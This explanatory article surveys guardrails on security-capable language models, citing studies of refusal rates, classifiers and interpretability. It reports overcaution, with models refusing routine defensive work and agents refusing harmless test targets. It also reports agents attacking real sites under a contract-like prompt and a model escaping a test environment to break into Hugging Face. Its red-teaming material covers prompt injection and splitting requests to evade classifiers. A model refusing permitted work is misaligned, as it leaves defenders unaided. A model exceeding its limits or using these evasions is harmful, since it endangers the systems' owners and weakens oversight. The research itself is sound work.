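# Guardrails on cybersecurity-capable language models: erratic refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

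## Security work by language models and the guardrails placed on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now find security flaws in a program's code and often write code that exploits them. Guardrails are the measures developers use to keep a model from giving this kind of help to people who would do harm with it. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. They also use automated filters, limit who may use which version, and review past use. Guardrails mistakenly block security staff doing routine work on their own systems, and a persistent attacker can sometimes talk or trick a model into helping anyway.

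### The vocabulary of security work

Nearly all work in the field starts from a vulnerability, which the glossary of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2018), defines as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process. NIST, the American standards agency, also counts weak security procedures and internal controls in its entry *vulnerability*. Vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, the open-source project that most server firmware (the low-level code that starts a machine) is based on. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found the flaw with an internal research model and helped to patch it, though the fix could take months to reach machines already in use.

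An exploit is software or data that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its owners did not intend. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate jobs. A flaw may be in code that no outsider can reach, or may only crash the program, and often the surest way to find out is to build the exploit and run it. Real attacks usually chain several small flaws together. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview worked. The model wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, compiled it and ran it. If the attempt failed, it read the error, adjusted its guess and tried again. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs in Cloudflare's trials, but they tended to write a thoughtful description of the problem and stop before completing the chain.

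A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attack on a network or system, done so that the owner can fix the weaknesses it reveals. The tester breaks in, gains extra privileges and moves from one machine to the next, much as a criminal would. Malware analysis is the study of malicious software such as viruses and worms, usually by taking a captured sample apart to learn what it does. Hardening means making a system more difficult to attack, for instance by patching it and switching off unneeded services. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation's glossary, defines hardening broadly, as processes that reduce vulnerabilities even if some means of attack remains.

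### What current models can do

Models are now very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a company benchmark. Opus 5.5, a cheaper and more widely available Anthropic model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Because those flaws were already public, the test is better for comparing models than for predicting how many unknown flaws either would find in new code.

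The models differ more sharply in exploitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Mythos 5.1 in September, describes a test that gave each model a set of known crashes in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and asked for an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences. A second test asked for both discovery and exploitation across 228 open-source projects, and its top grade required taking control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found something in roughly 79% to 80% of trials, but they reached the top grade 17, 13 and 4 times respectively.

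Because of that gap, a guardrail against writing exploits restricts the skill that sets the strongest models apart, while one against finding bugs mostly restricts a skill that weaker models also have.

Outside evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June 2026 that the practical advance from Mythos Preview was unclear, partly because models had already scored near the ceiling on the available tests for finding flaws in source code. Still, *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that rise presumably reflects how hard the organisations were looking. Mozilla alone attributed 271 vulnerabilities, all since fixed in Firefox, to work with Mythos Preview, according to *US Limits on Anthropic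 Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Scanning a codebase for flaws is what security people call a dual-use task, because it helps both defenders and attackers. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to scan more than fifty of its own code repositories, found bugs, and fixed the ones that needed fixing. An intruder who had stolen those repositories could have given the model the same instruction, received the same list of bugs, and used it to choose a way in. The wording of such a request may not show whether it came from a defender or an attacker.

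Dual use comes in degrees, and Anthropic sorted security requests into four categories in July 2026 when it explained the filters on Fable 5, the version of its top model for general use:

- Prohibited use covers work that gives attackers far more than it gives defenders, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual use takes in penetration testing and exploit development, which professionals do every day but which imitate a real attack by design.
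- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign use includes malware analysis, patching and the defensive configuration that makes up much of hardening.

Anthropic wrote that, in the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A model cannot reliably determine either from a prompt, so developers rely instead on features of the request that usually accompany good or bad intent.

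Anthropic used difficulty to decide which flaws Fable 5 could look for, aiming to block the discovery of those that other widely available models could not find. It reasoned that attackers gain little from a result they could get elsewhere, while defenders gain from every flaw they can fix. Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a simpler test. It lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users receive. A company normally has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the binary.

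The rule is sensible, but it can allow scans by attackers and block scans by defenders. Anyone can download the source of an open-source project such as EDK II, so an attacker can scan it as freely as its maintainers can. A hospital that wants to check a program it bought may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for the searches it blocks.

### One request and four layers

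No guardrail is reliable alone, so developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. Anthropic uses four layers for Fable: access controls, safety training, classifiers and later monitoring. Suppose a user uploads a web server's source code, asks for its vulnerabilities, and then asks for a working exploit against one of them.

Access rules apply before the user types anything. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Ordinary customers get Fable, while organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. These rules are based on the customer's identity and stated purpose, which the text of a request cannot establish. They cannot predict what a customer will later ask for or detect whether someone has stolen the account.

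The model's own training takes effect once the model reads the request. A refusal here means a decision by the model itself to decline all or part of a task. The model has more information than any other layer because it sees the code, the conversation so far and whatever the user has said about the purpose, but it cannot check any of this. Someone who writes "I own this server" may be lying, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

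Trained refusals are also uneven. Cloudflare received Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards of a public release, and the model still refused some legitimate work. In one case it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. It responded differently when the request was reworded. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary. Fable 5.1, without its outer safeguards or product instructions, gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single prompts and refused none of the benign ones. Those figures pool 16 policy areas, and Anthropic graded the harmful prompts strictly, so they are only a rough guide to error rates on security requests.

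The next guardrail is a set of classifiers, smaller automated systems that check whether a request or reply is harmful and can stop it. Fable 5.1 runs a quick check on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate model. When a classifier stops a request or reply, this is called a block rather than a refusal, though users may find the two hard to tell apart. In the web-server example, the classifiers should allow the scan of the source code and block the request for an exploit. On most of its interfaces, Anthropic then sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets some kind of answer. This is called a fallback.

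A classifier evaluates only the exchange it is given, so it has trouble detecting a purpose that the exchange doesn't reveal. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly documented flaws. When its testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked them. In ten sessions, they broke the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or overall aim, and Fable 5.1 answered. Six of those sessions still produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical attacking steps. The weakness is real, but in this test exploiting it took a lot of manual effort and gave the testers little help.

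The last guardrail is monitoring, in which staff and automated tools review past use for patterns of misuse. Unlike a classifier, they can look across many conversations, and may find that a string of innocent-looking requests from one account adds up to something harmful. By then the user already has the answers, so the company can close the account or improve its classifier but cannot take back an exploit. It also cannot see any part of the work that the user did on another company's model.

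### False positives and false negatives

A guardrail produces a false positive when it refuses or blocks a legitimate request, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Harmful requests are probably a small minority of security requests, so even an accurate classifier can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Consider a hypothetical 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests, miss one, and block 4,995 legitimate requests, which make up about 98% of everything it blocks.

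Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip past. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. After a dispute with the US government took the model offline in June 2026, the company added a classifier that blocked more routine coding and debugging. Pogorelec reported that cybersecurity blocks later fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in early testing. The drop could come from fewer false positives or more false negatives, but Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which would point to fewer false positives.

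### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers defeat guardrails in two ways that call for different defences. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who deliberately words a request so that the system does what its guardrails should prevent, for example by presenting an attack on a real company as a classroom exercise.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose an engineer asks a security agent to review a software package from the internet. The agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line. Somebody has planted a sentence in the package's documentation telling any AI reviewer to leave one folder out of its report. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and leaves the folder out, so the engineer receives a clean report and installs the package.

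Guardrails against misuse do little to protect that engineer. Verification would correctly confirm that the engineer is trustworthy and has a legitimate job to do. A classifier that detects offensive work might find nothing to block, since reviewing a package is defensive and leaving out a folder is not an attack technique. The attacker has no account to suspend and never spoke to the model directly. Protection has to come mainly from how the agent treats the text it reads and from limits on what it can do without asking.

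## How often models refuse defenders and help attackers

Researchers measure false positives by giving a model security requests they know are legitimate and counting how many it refuses. They measure false negatives by counting how many harmful requests it answers. Published false positive rates on security work range from under 1% to 100%. The models differ, but the tests also differ in who wrote the requests, who decided which ones were harmful, and whether a vague answer counts as a refusal.

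### Early measurements

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) introduced the false refusal rate in *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta. This rate is the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. The team measured it with borderline prompts, which may look malicious but show no bad intent. A request for help scanning a network for open ports is a typical example.

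Several models refused fewer than 15% of these prompts, but CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, refused 70%. It did about as well as other leading models of the time on real attack requests, so that half of the test alone would not have revealed the problem. On average, models complied with 28% of attack requests, down from 52% in the first version of the tests a few months earlier. Bhatt and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the industry was paying attention, but the two rounds tested different models, which may explain part of it.

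### Questions from a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI used questions that defenders typed while under attack. They collected 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student "blue teams" keep live computer systems running while professional "red teams" try to break in. The organisers authorise all of this activity, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a false positive without judging anyone's motives.

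The three models in the study all date from 2024, so its refusal rates are historical. Together they refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, 6.6%. The average of those three rates is almost exactly the overall rate, so each model probably handled about a third of the conversations. If students put different questions to different models, some of the difference in refusal rates comes from the questions.

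Refusal rates depended more on the task than on the model. They reached 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, while no model refused any request to analyse logs. It is surprising that hardening had the highest rate, since it is purely defensive.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the students' prompts for eleven words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one and 11.2% of the rest. They then searched for signs of authorisation, such as "blue team" or "authorized". Models refused prompts with these signs more often than those without, at 21.8% against 11.6%. They refused 50.0% of the prompts that had both an attack word and a sign of authorisation.

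### How much the attack words explain

Models refused prompts containing attack words at nearly three times the rate of prompts without them. But very few prompts contained these words, so they were almost useless for predicting which prompts a model would refuse.

The published percentages imply that only about 5% of prompts contained an attack word. Models refused 30.5% of prompts with an attack word and 11.2% of those without one, and the overall rate of 12.2% is very close to the lower figure. The whole numbers that fit best are 36 refusals out of 118 prompts with an attack word, and 255 out of 2,272 without one. About seven in eight refusals therefore involved no attack word. The 36 refusals also overstate the effect of attack words, because models would have refused about 13 of those 118 prompts anyway at the 11.2% rate.

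To test whether refusals could be predicted, the researchers trained simple programs to guess which prompts had been refused, and scored them by AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

Attack words appear in about 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones. In most random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, neither contains an attack word, so a program that looks only for those words has to guess which was refused. Its AUC is about 0.54. Campbell and colleagues gave their program the signs of authorisation as well and got 0.572.

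A program that used embeddings did far better, at 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Refused prompts also tended to have similar embeddings. Among the ten closest neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of prompts that were not refused. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning resembles harmful content, whatever the exact words.

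That is plausible, though an embedding also reflects a prompt's topic, phrasing and vocabulary, and a high score does not show which of these the models responded to. Students facing the same attack may also have asked nearly the same question, and near-copies in the training and test data would make prediction look easier than it is. The results do rule out a simple word filter as the main cause, so a student who avoided words like "exploit" would have escaped few of these refusals. The embedding result contradicts Scale AI's own summary of the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), which calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

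### Weak points in the competition study

The authorisation result is based on few prompts. By the same arithmetic, roughly 130 to 140 prompts contained a sign of authorisation, and models refused about 30 of them. The 50.0% refusal rate is about five refusals out of ten prompts, so one different answer would have changed it by about ten percentage points. The search also counted phrases such as "our network" and "competition" as signs of authorisation, though students could use them without claiming permission.

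Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the authorisation from that of the task by having a model rewrite prompts without the authorisation language. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about eleven refusals. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the technical request stays the same. But they rewrote only prompts that had already been refused, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some of the eleven might have been answered without the rewrite.

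The method of detecting refusals causes more trouble. A program searched each response for set phrases and counted it as a refusal if it contained even one. The list included "I can't help", which is reasonable, but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a good analysis of a suspicious file might contain.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had flagged 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, counted 35%. The program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. Applying these error rates to the whole set removes about 100 false refusals and adds about 100 missed ones, which leaves the total close to 12%. The overall rate may therefore be about right, but only because the two kinds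 of error happen to cancel.

The refusal rates by task are less reliable. If helpful answers about malware are more likely to contain the giveaway phrases than helpful answers about logs, the program exaggerated the difference between the two tasks' refusal rates. Most of the comparisons also look at one factor at a time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of asking about malware from the effect of using attack words, since the two often occur together. It is also somewhat unclear what the 12.2% measures, because the paper counts flat refusals, deflections and uselessly generic advice together, while Campbell's summary describes the figure as outright refusals only.

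### Newer models in conversation

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested both errors on more recent models. They took 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site, and three security experts sorted them into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. Ambiguous requests concerned a dual-use skill or left the user's authorisation unclear. The researchers gave each question once to each of eight models, with no earlier conversation.

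The eight models were each asked 25 benign questions, and they gave full answers 199 times out of 200. This may not be a real improvement on 12.2%, because the three experts had kept only questions they all considered clearly benign, and the requests of students in the middle of an attack were presumably less clear-cut. On the 50 ambiguous questions, the models gave full answers 301 times out of 400.

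| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*Responses to 50 ambiguous security questions, from Yang and colleagues. A partial answer is useful but holds back the operational details.*

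Of the 99 shortfalls, 76 were partial answers, 14 were blocks by the provider's outer systems, and only 9 were refusals by the model. GPT-5.6 Sol never refused, so it would get a perfect helpfulness score on a test that counted only refusals, even though it left 20 of the 50 questions without a full answer. Sol can still refuse when the outer systems no longer block a request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* gives penetration tests on live systems as an example.

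The same models also fully answered 102 of 200 high-risk requests. On a set of 75 questions, 25 from each category, Opus 4.6 gave 72 full answers, so at least 22 of those were to high-risk questions. Sol gave 44 full answers, and its provider blocked 19 other questions.

These results depend on the experts' labels. In one question labelled high-risk, someone who wanted to test their own website's login page asked whether a password-guessing tool could make its attempts seem to come from many addresses. The experts decided that a model should refuse because the answer would help someone get around a limit on login attempts. Another expert might have allowed an answer, and the question was already on a public website. Yang and colleagues judged how much capability each answer contained but didn't check whether it would work in an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the grading, including for its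 own answers, though the experts reviewed 200 responses and confirmed the grade for each.

### Agents sent to test real websites

A chatbot's answer still needs somebody to act on it, whereas a security agent can run the commands itself. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities in websites belonging to power companies, government bodies, healthcare providers and transport operators. The researchers, most of them at the security company Gray Swan AI, argue that models should always refuse offensive work against these four sectors. They ran three tests:

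- In the dummy test, the target was a harmless toy server that merely carried the web address of a real organisation. Refusing was a false positive.
- The scoped test used the real organisation's website, passed through a relay that added a few pages with deliberate flaws. The prompt described an authorised assessment, with a defined scope and rules of engagement, and allowed active testing only on the added pages. By the researchers' standard, the agent should have refused.
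- In the planning test, the agent visited the unaltered website, studied one feature and wrote a plan for testing it. The prompt forbade any active exploitation.

| Model | Dummy test | Scoped test | Planning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
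| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

*Refusal rates from Jones and colleagues.*

Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless job and accepted every job that the researchers thought it should refuse. In the dummy test, it and GPT-5.2 cited American computer crime law and objected that the target was a real production website. Their only evidence was the address, and a quick look at the server would have shown them a bare demonstration page.

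The scoped test used more realistic pages than the dummy test, and it replaced a short instruction to exploit any flaw as fully as possible with a prompt that read like a professional contract. Jones and colleagues attribute the models' compliance mainly to the contract. When they asked the models afterwards why they had complied, scope and authorisation were among the most common reasons. Such explanations are weak evidence, however, because 69% of those in the planning test mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt had never stated.

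The researchers wanted an agent to inspect its target, recognise that it was a real and sensitive system, and then refuse. This happened in only 18 of 800 runs of the scoped test. Even GPT-5.2, the strictest model, inspected the target first in only 13 of its 62 refusals. In the planning test, models were asked about the target after loading the first page. They correctly identified a production website 44% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, but almost always carried on.

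The agents were much easier to fool when a real site appeared under an address that normally refers to the user's own computer, and they recognised the site as real at most 15% of the time. Jones and colleagues propose that agents check a target's security certificate, server responses and content before deciding, instead of relying on a name the user supplied.

The ICML abstract for *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports that six of the eight models had a 0% refusal rate when asked to identify vulnerabilities in real systems. That figure matches the planning test, in which the agents attacked nothing, so the result is milder than it sounds. The researchers argue that a person or a less careful model could carry out the plan. In the scoped test, where agents did attack the added pages, three models never refused and three others refused at most 5% of the time.

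It is also debatable whether these were errors. Hospitals and power companies hire penetration testers, who would give an agent much the same scope and rules, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. Jones and colleagues accept that an agent cannot reliably verify authorisation, and they offer their list of four forbidden sectors as a starting point for discussion. Their results leave little doubt that most of these models would work against critical infrastructure if given a document that anybody could write.

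Both sets of results come from requests that gave some hint of the user's intent. *When harmful intent dissolves into technical detail* instead tested nine coding agents on 2,200 harmful requests that did not state any harmful aim. The agents varied widely in how safely they handled them.

### Whether one error is the price of the other

A model may be able to rarely help attackers without refusing many defenders. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined the general tradeoff in 21 models, using both everyday and harmful requests, and found practically no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both error rates below 1%.

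A stricter filter still produces more false positives, but the comparison between models suggests that some of them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than others do. A developer whose model has a high false positive rate therefore cannot assume that the model is safer as a result. Several of the models compared were small, and none of the requests were chosen for security work, where harmless and harmful requests look more alike. Sonnet 4.5's results are still consistent with the comparison, since it both refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones.

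Comparing refusal rates across security tests is also risky because, as *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out, many test sets mix requests to write malicious software with requests to explain how it works. A model might refuse to write a program that records keystrokes but still explain how one works. Its overall refusal rate then depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for comparing the newest models. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. One of its five parts is adapted from CyberSecEval. The index deliberately covers only harms with no legitimate use, so it is little help in judging how models handle the dual-use requests that cause defenders most of their trouble.

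### What refusals cost security teams

In August 2026 Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, used the term "safety penalty" for the harm that refusals do to defenders. After each refusal an analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an attack there may be no time for that. Talos's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished the analysis late.

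Cisco Talos acknowledges that few organisations could have switched so quickly. It also argues that attackers avoid this problem, because they can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or strip the safety training out of one. That is true of attackers who are satisfied with those models. But guardrails would do more harm than good overall only if open-weight models were also nearly as useful for attacks as the restricted ones. Cisco Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but it gives no measurements of this, or of how often security teams meet refusals.

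Refusals also interrupt non-urgent work. *Open models open harnesses open security* describes a team that tried to review the security of its own software with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both refused, although Sol first outlined some possible lines of attack. The team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

Some companies move to local models to keep their work confidential rather than to escape refusals. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the vulnerability company Crowdfense, said in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that the company looks for flaws and writes exploits on its own machines so that the material never leaves them. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak could let criminals use it before a fix exists.

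Cisco Talos sets out four ways for a security team to keep working:

- It can run a model on its own hardware and set its own rules, if it can afford the chips and find the staff.
- It can rent managed computing capacity for a model of its choice. Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared services may bring the provider's guardrails back.
- It can keep using a cloud model and send anything that model refuses to a smaller, less restricted one. This is the cheapest to start, but the two models may interpret a request differently.
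- Organisations in the same industry can pay for a shared model, provided they agree on who may use it and for what. An attack on the whole industry would have everyone competing for it at once.

The third option automatically passes every request the first model refuses to a second model, including requests from an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. Cisco Talos says little about this drawback. The team would need its own controls on the second model, and Cisco Talos does recommend that organisations set their own safeguards.

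Refusals are harder to notice when the work is automated. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the job manually. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might skip the refused step, leave a system exposed and report that the job is done, although they did not test any agents.

*When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security company CrowdStrike, suggests that defenders can treat a guardrail's reaction to a piece of code as a clue that the code contains a flaw. An attacker with the same code could presumably use the same clue.

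Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing how often their models refuse. Based on the results from Yang and colleagues, the audit should also count partial answers and blocks, because outright refusals made up less than a tenth of the cases in which a model did not fully answer an ambiguous question.

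## Why the same security task is refused once and accepted the next time

A refusal rate is an average over many requests, so it doesn't show how inconsistently a model can respond to the same one. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that, in its tests, Mythos Preview refused to do vulnerability research on one of the company's projects. After an unrelated change to the project's environment, the model agreed to do the same research on the same code. It came without the usual outer safeguards, so the refusal presumably came from its training rather than from an external block.

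Cloudflare sometimes got a different answer when it resent an identical request. This makes the first case harder to interpret, because the model might have changed its answer even if the environment had stayed the same.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually start from a written policy, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Irregular. The developers derive example requests from the policy, some written by people and some generated by models, and train their model to refuse the malicious ones. In a common form of this training, people or another model rate alternative answers, and the model being trained becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly.

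No set of training examples covers every request, so the model has to generalise to requests outside the set. This creates an implicit boundary between what it tends to answer and what it tends to refuse. Developers influence the boundary only indirectly, through the examples, so the model can refuse requests the policy allows or answer requests the policy prohibits.

Rewording a request rarely changes the model's answer unless the request is near the boundary between what the model accepts and what it refuses, where a small change can be enough. Many security requests probably fall near that boundary, since a request to audit stored passwords shares most of its vocabulary and many of its steps with a request to steal them. This fits the finding by Campbell and colleagues that refused questions tended to be similar in meaning, even when they contained no attack words.

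### The same actions under two preambles

Linder and colleagues describe two prompts that differed only in their preambles. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords or keys, download them, and delete the past day's activity logs. Three leading models refused the prompt whose preamble stated a malicious purpose and complied with the other.

The refusal was reasonable because the user had announced a bad purpose. The acceptance is more worrying, because security experts rated the request as having limited defensive benefit and being unusual in routine defence, and an attacker can leave out the stated purpose. Linder and colleagues therefore want refusals to depend on a request's technical content, which they rate on five scales.

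In the same paper, the models also refused to help collect users' posts from a website that tries to keep automated tools out, yet they complied with the password search, which is arguably more harmful. But the scraping prompt was full of suspicious phrases such as "reverse engineer" and "bypass rate limiting", while the password search read like an ordinary list of chores for a system administrator.

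Claims of permission seem to have made refusals more likely in the cyber-defence competition and less likely in the website tests by Jones and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a defender couldn't use them to predict whether mentioning permission would help.

### What researchers find inside the models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, gives some idea of why framing matters so much. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for prompts that a model refuses and for prompts that it answers, and the difference between the two averages is called a direction. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one such direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, while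 adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions in a model's activations that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes Linder and colleagues' matched pair less surprising. The paper studies OLMo-3, a small model whose developers also released its earlier training stages. The model's representation of moral content formed before any safety training, but its refusal direction was almost entirely new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor, on a scale where 1 means identical.

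Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's activations between matched requests to see which parts affected its decisions. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgements drew on much broader content. Deleting the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged.

If security refusals work this way, a preamble could influence a refusal more than the actions requested after it, because it changes the harm signal without changing the task. But the evidence is thin. The swapping experiment supporting this account used one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a similar test on a Llama model suggested that its refusals drew on broad moral content.

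Mistaken refusals also differ from correct ones in the model's internal representations. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared the two in a small Llama model on tasks such as translation and code-breaking. Correct refusals pointed in much the same direction across tasks, while mistaken refusals varied in direction from task to task and stayed close to the answered requests for the same task. So a small shift may be enough to make the model refuse a harmless request, and a shift that causes a refusal on one task may not cause one on another.

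This makes mistaken refusals hard to remove with a single adjustment. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eleven groups of prompts, including unsafe, unclear and harmless ones. The directions differed, but strengthening any of them raised correct and mistaken refusals together. Maskey and colleagues instead adjusted the model separately for each task, which eliminated the mistaken refusals in their test and did less damage to the correct ones.

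All of these experiments used open models, mostly small ones, and few of the prompts were about security work. The results suggest a mechanism for what Cloudflare saw but cannot confirm that Mythos Preview works the same way.

### Irrelevant material and long sessions

An agent reads files, tool output and its own earlier steps as well as the user's request, and even meaningless text can change how often it refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random padding.

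GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks throughout.

The padding also made agents worse at harmless tasks, with GPT-4.1-nano's score falling from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's falling to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work, which could leave a job half done.

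The number of steps an agent has taken may matter too. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests with images to 11 models, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Every model refused less often when it had tools. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of failing to refuse rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 14.6% to 16.8%.

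Failures also became more common with each extra tool call. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets buried under tool output. But the causation could partly run the other way, since a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to keep zooming in. Their stronger evidence is that repeating the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average.

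The tools' output seemed to matter very little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to a failure rate of 34.2%, almost the same as the 34.0% with a real one. These were not security tasks, but a security agent can easily make dozens of tool calls in one session, and repeating the request before a risky step would be an easy precaution.

### Random sampling

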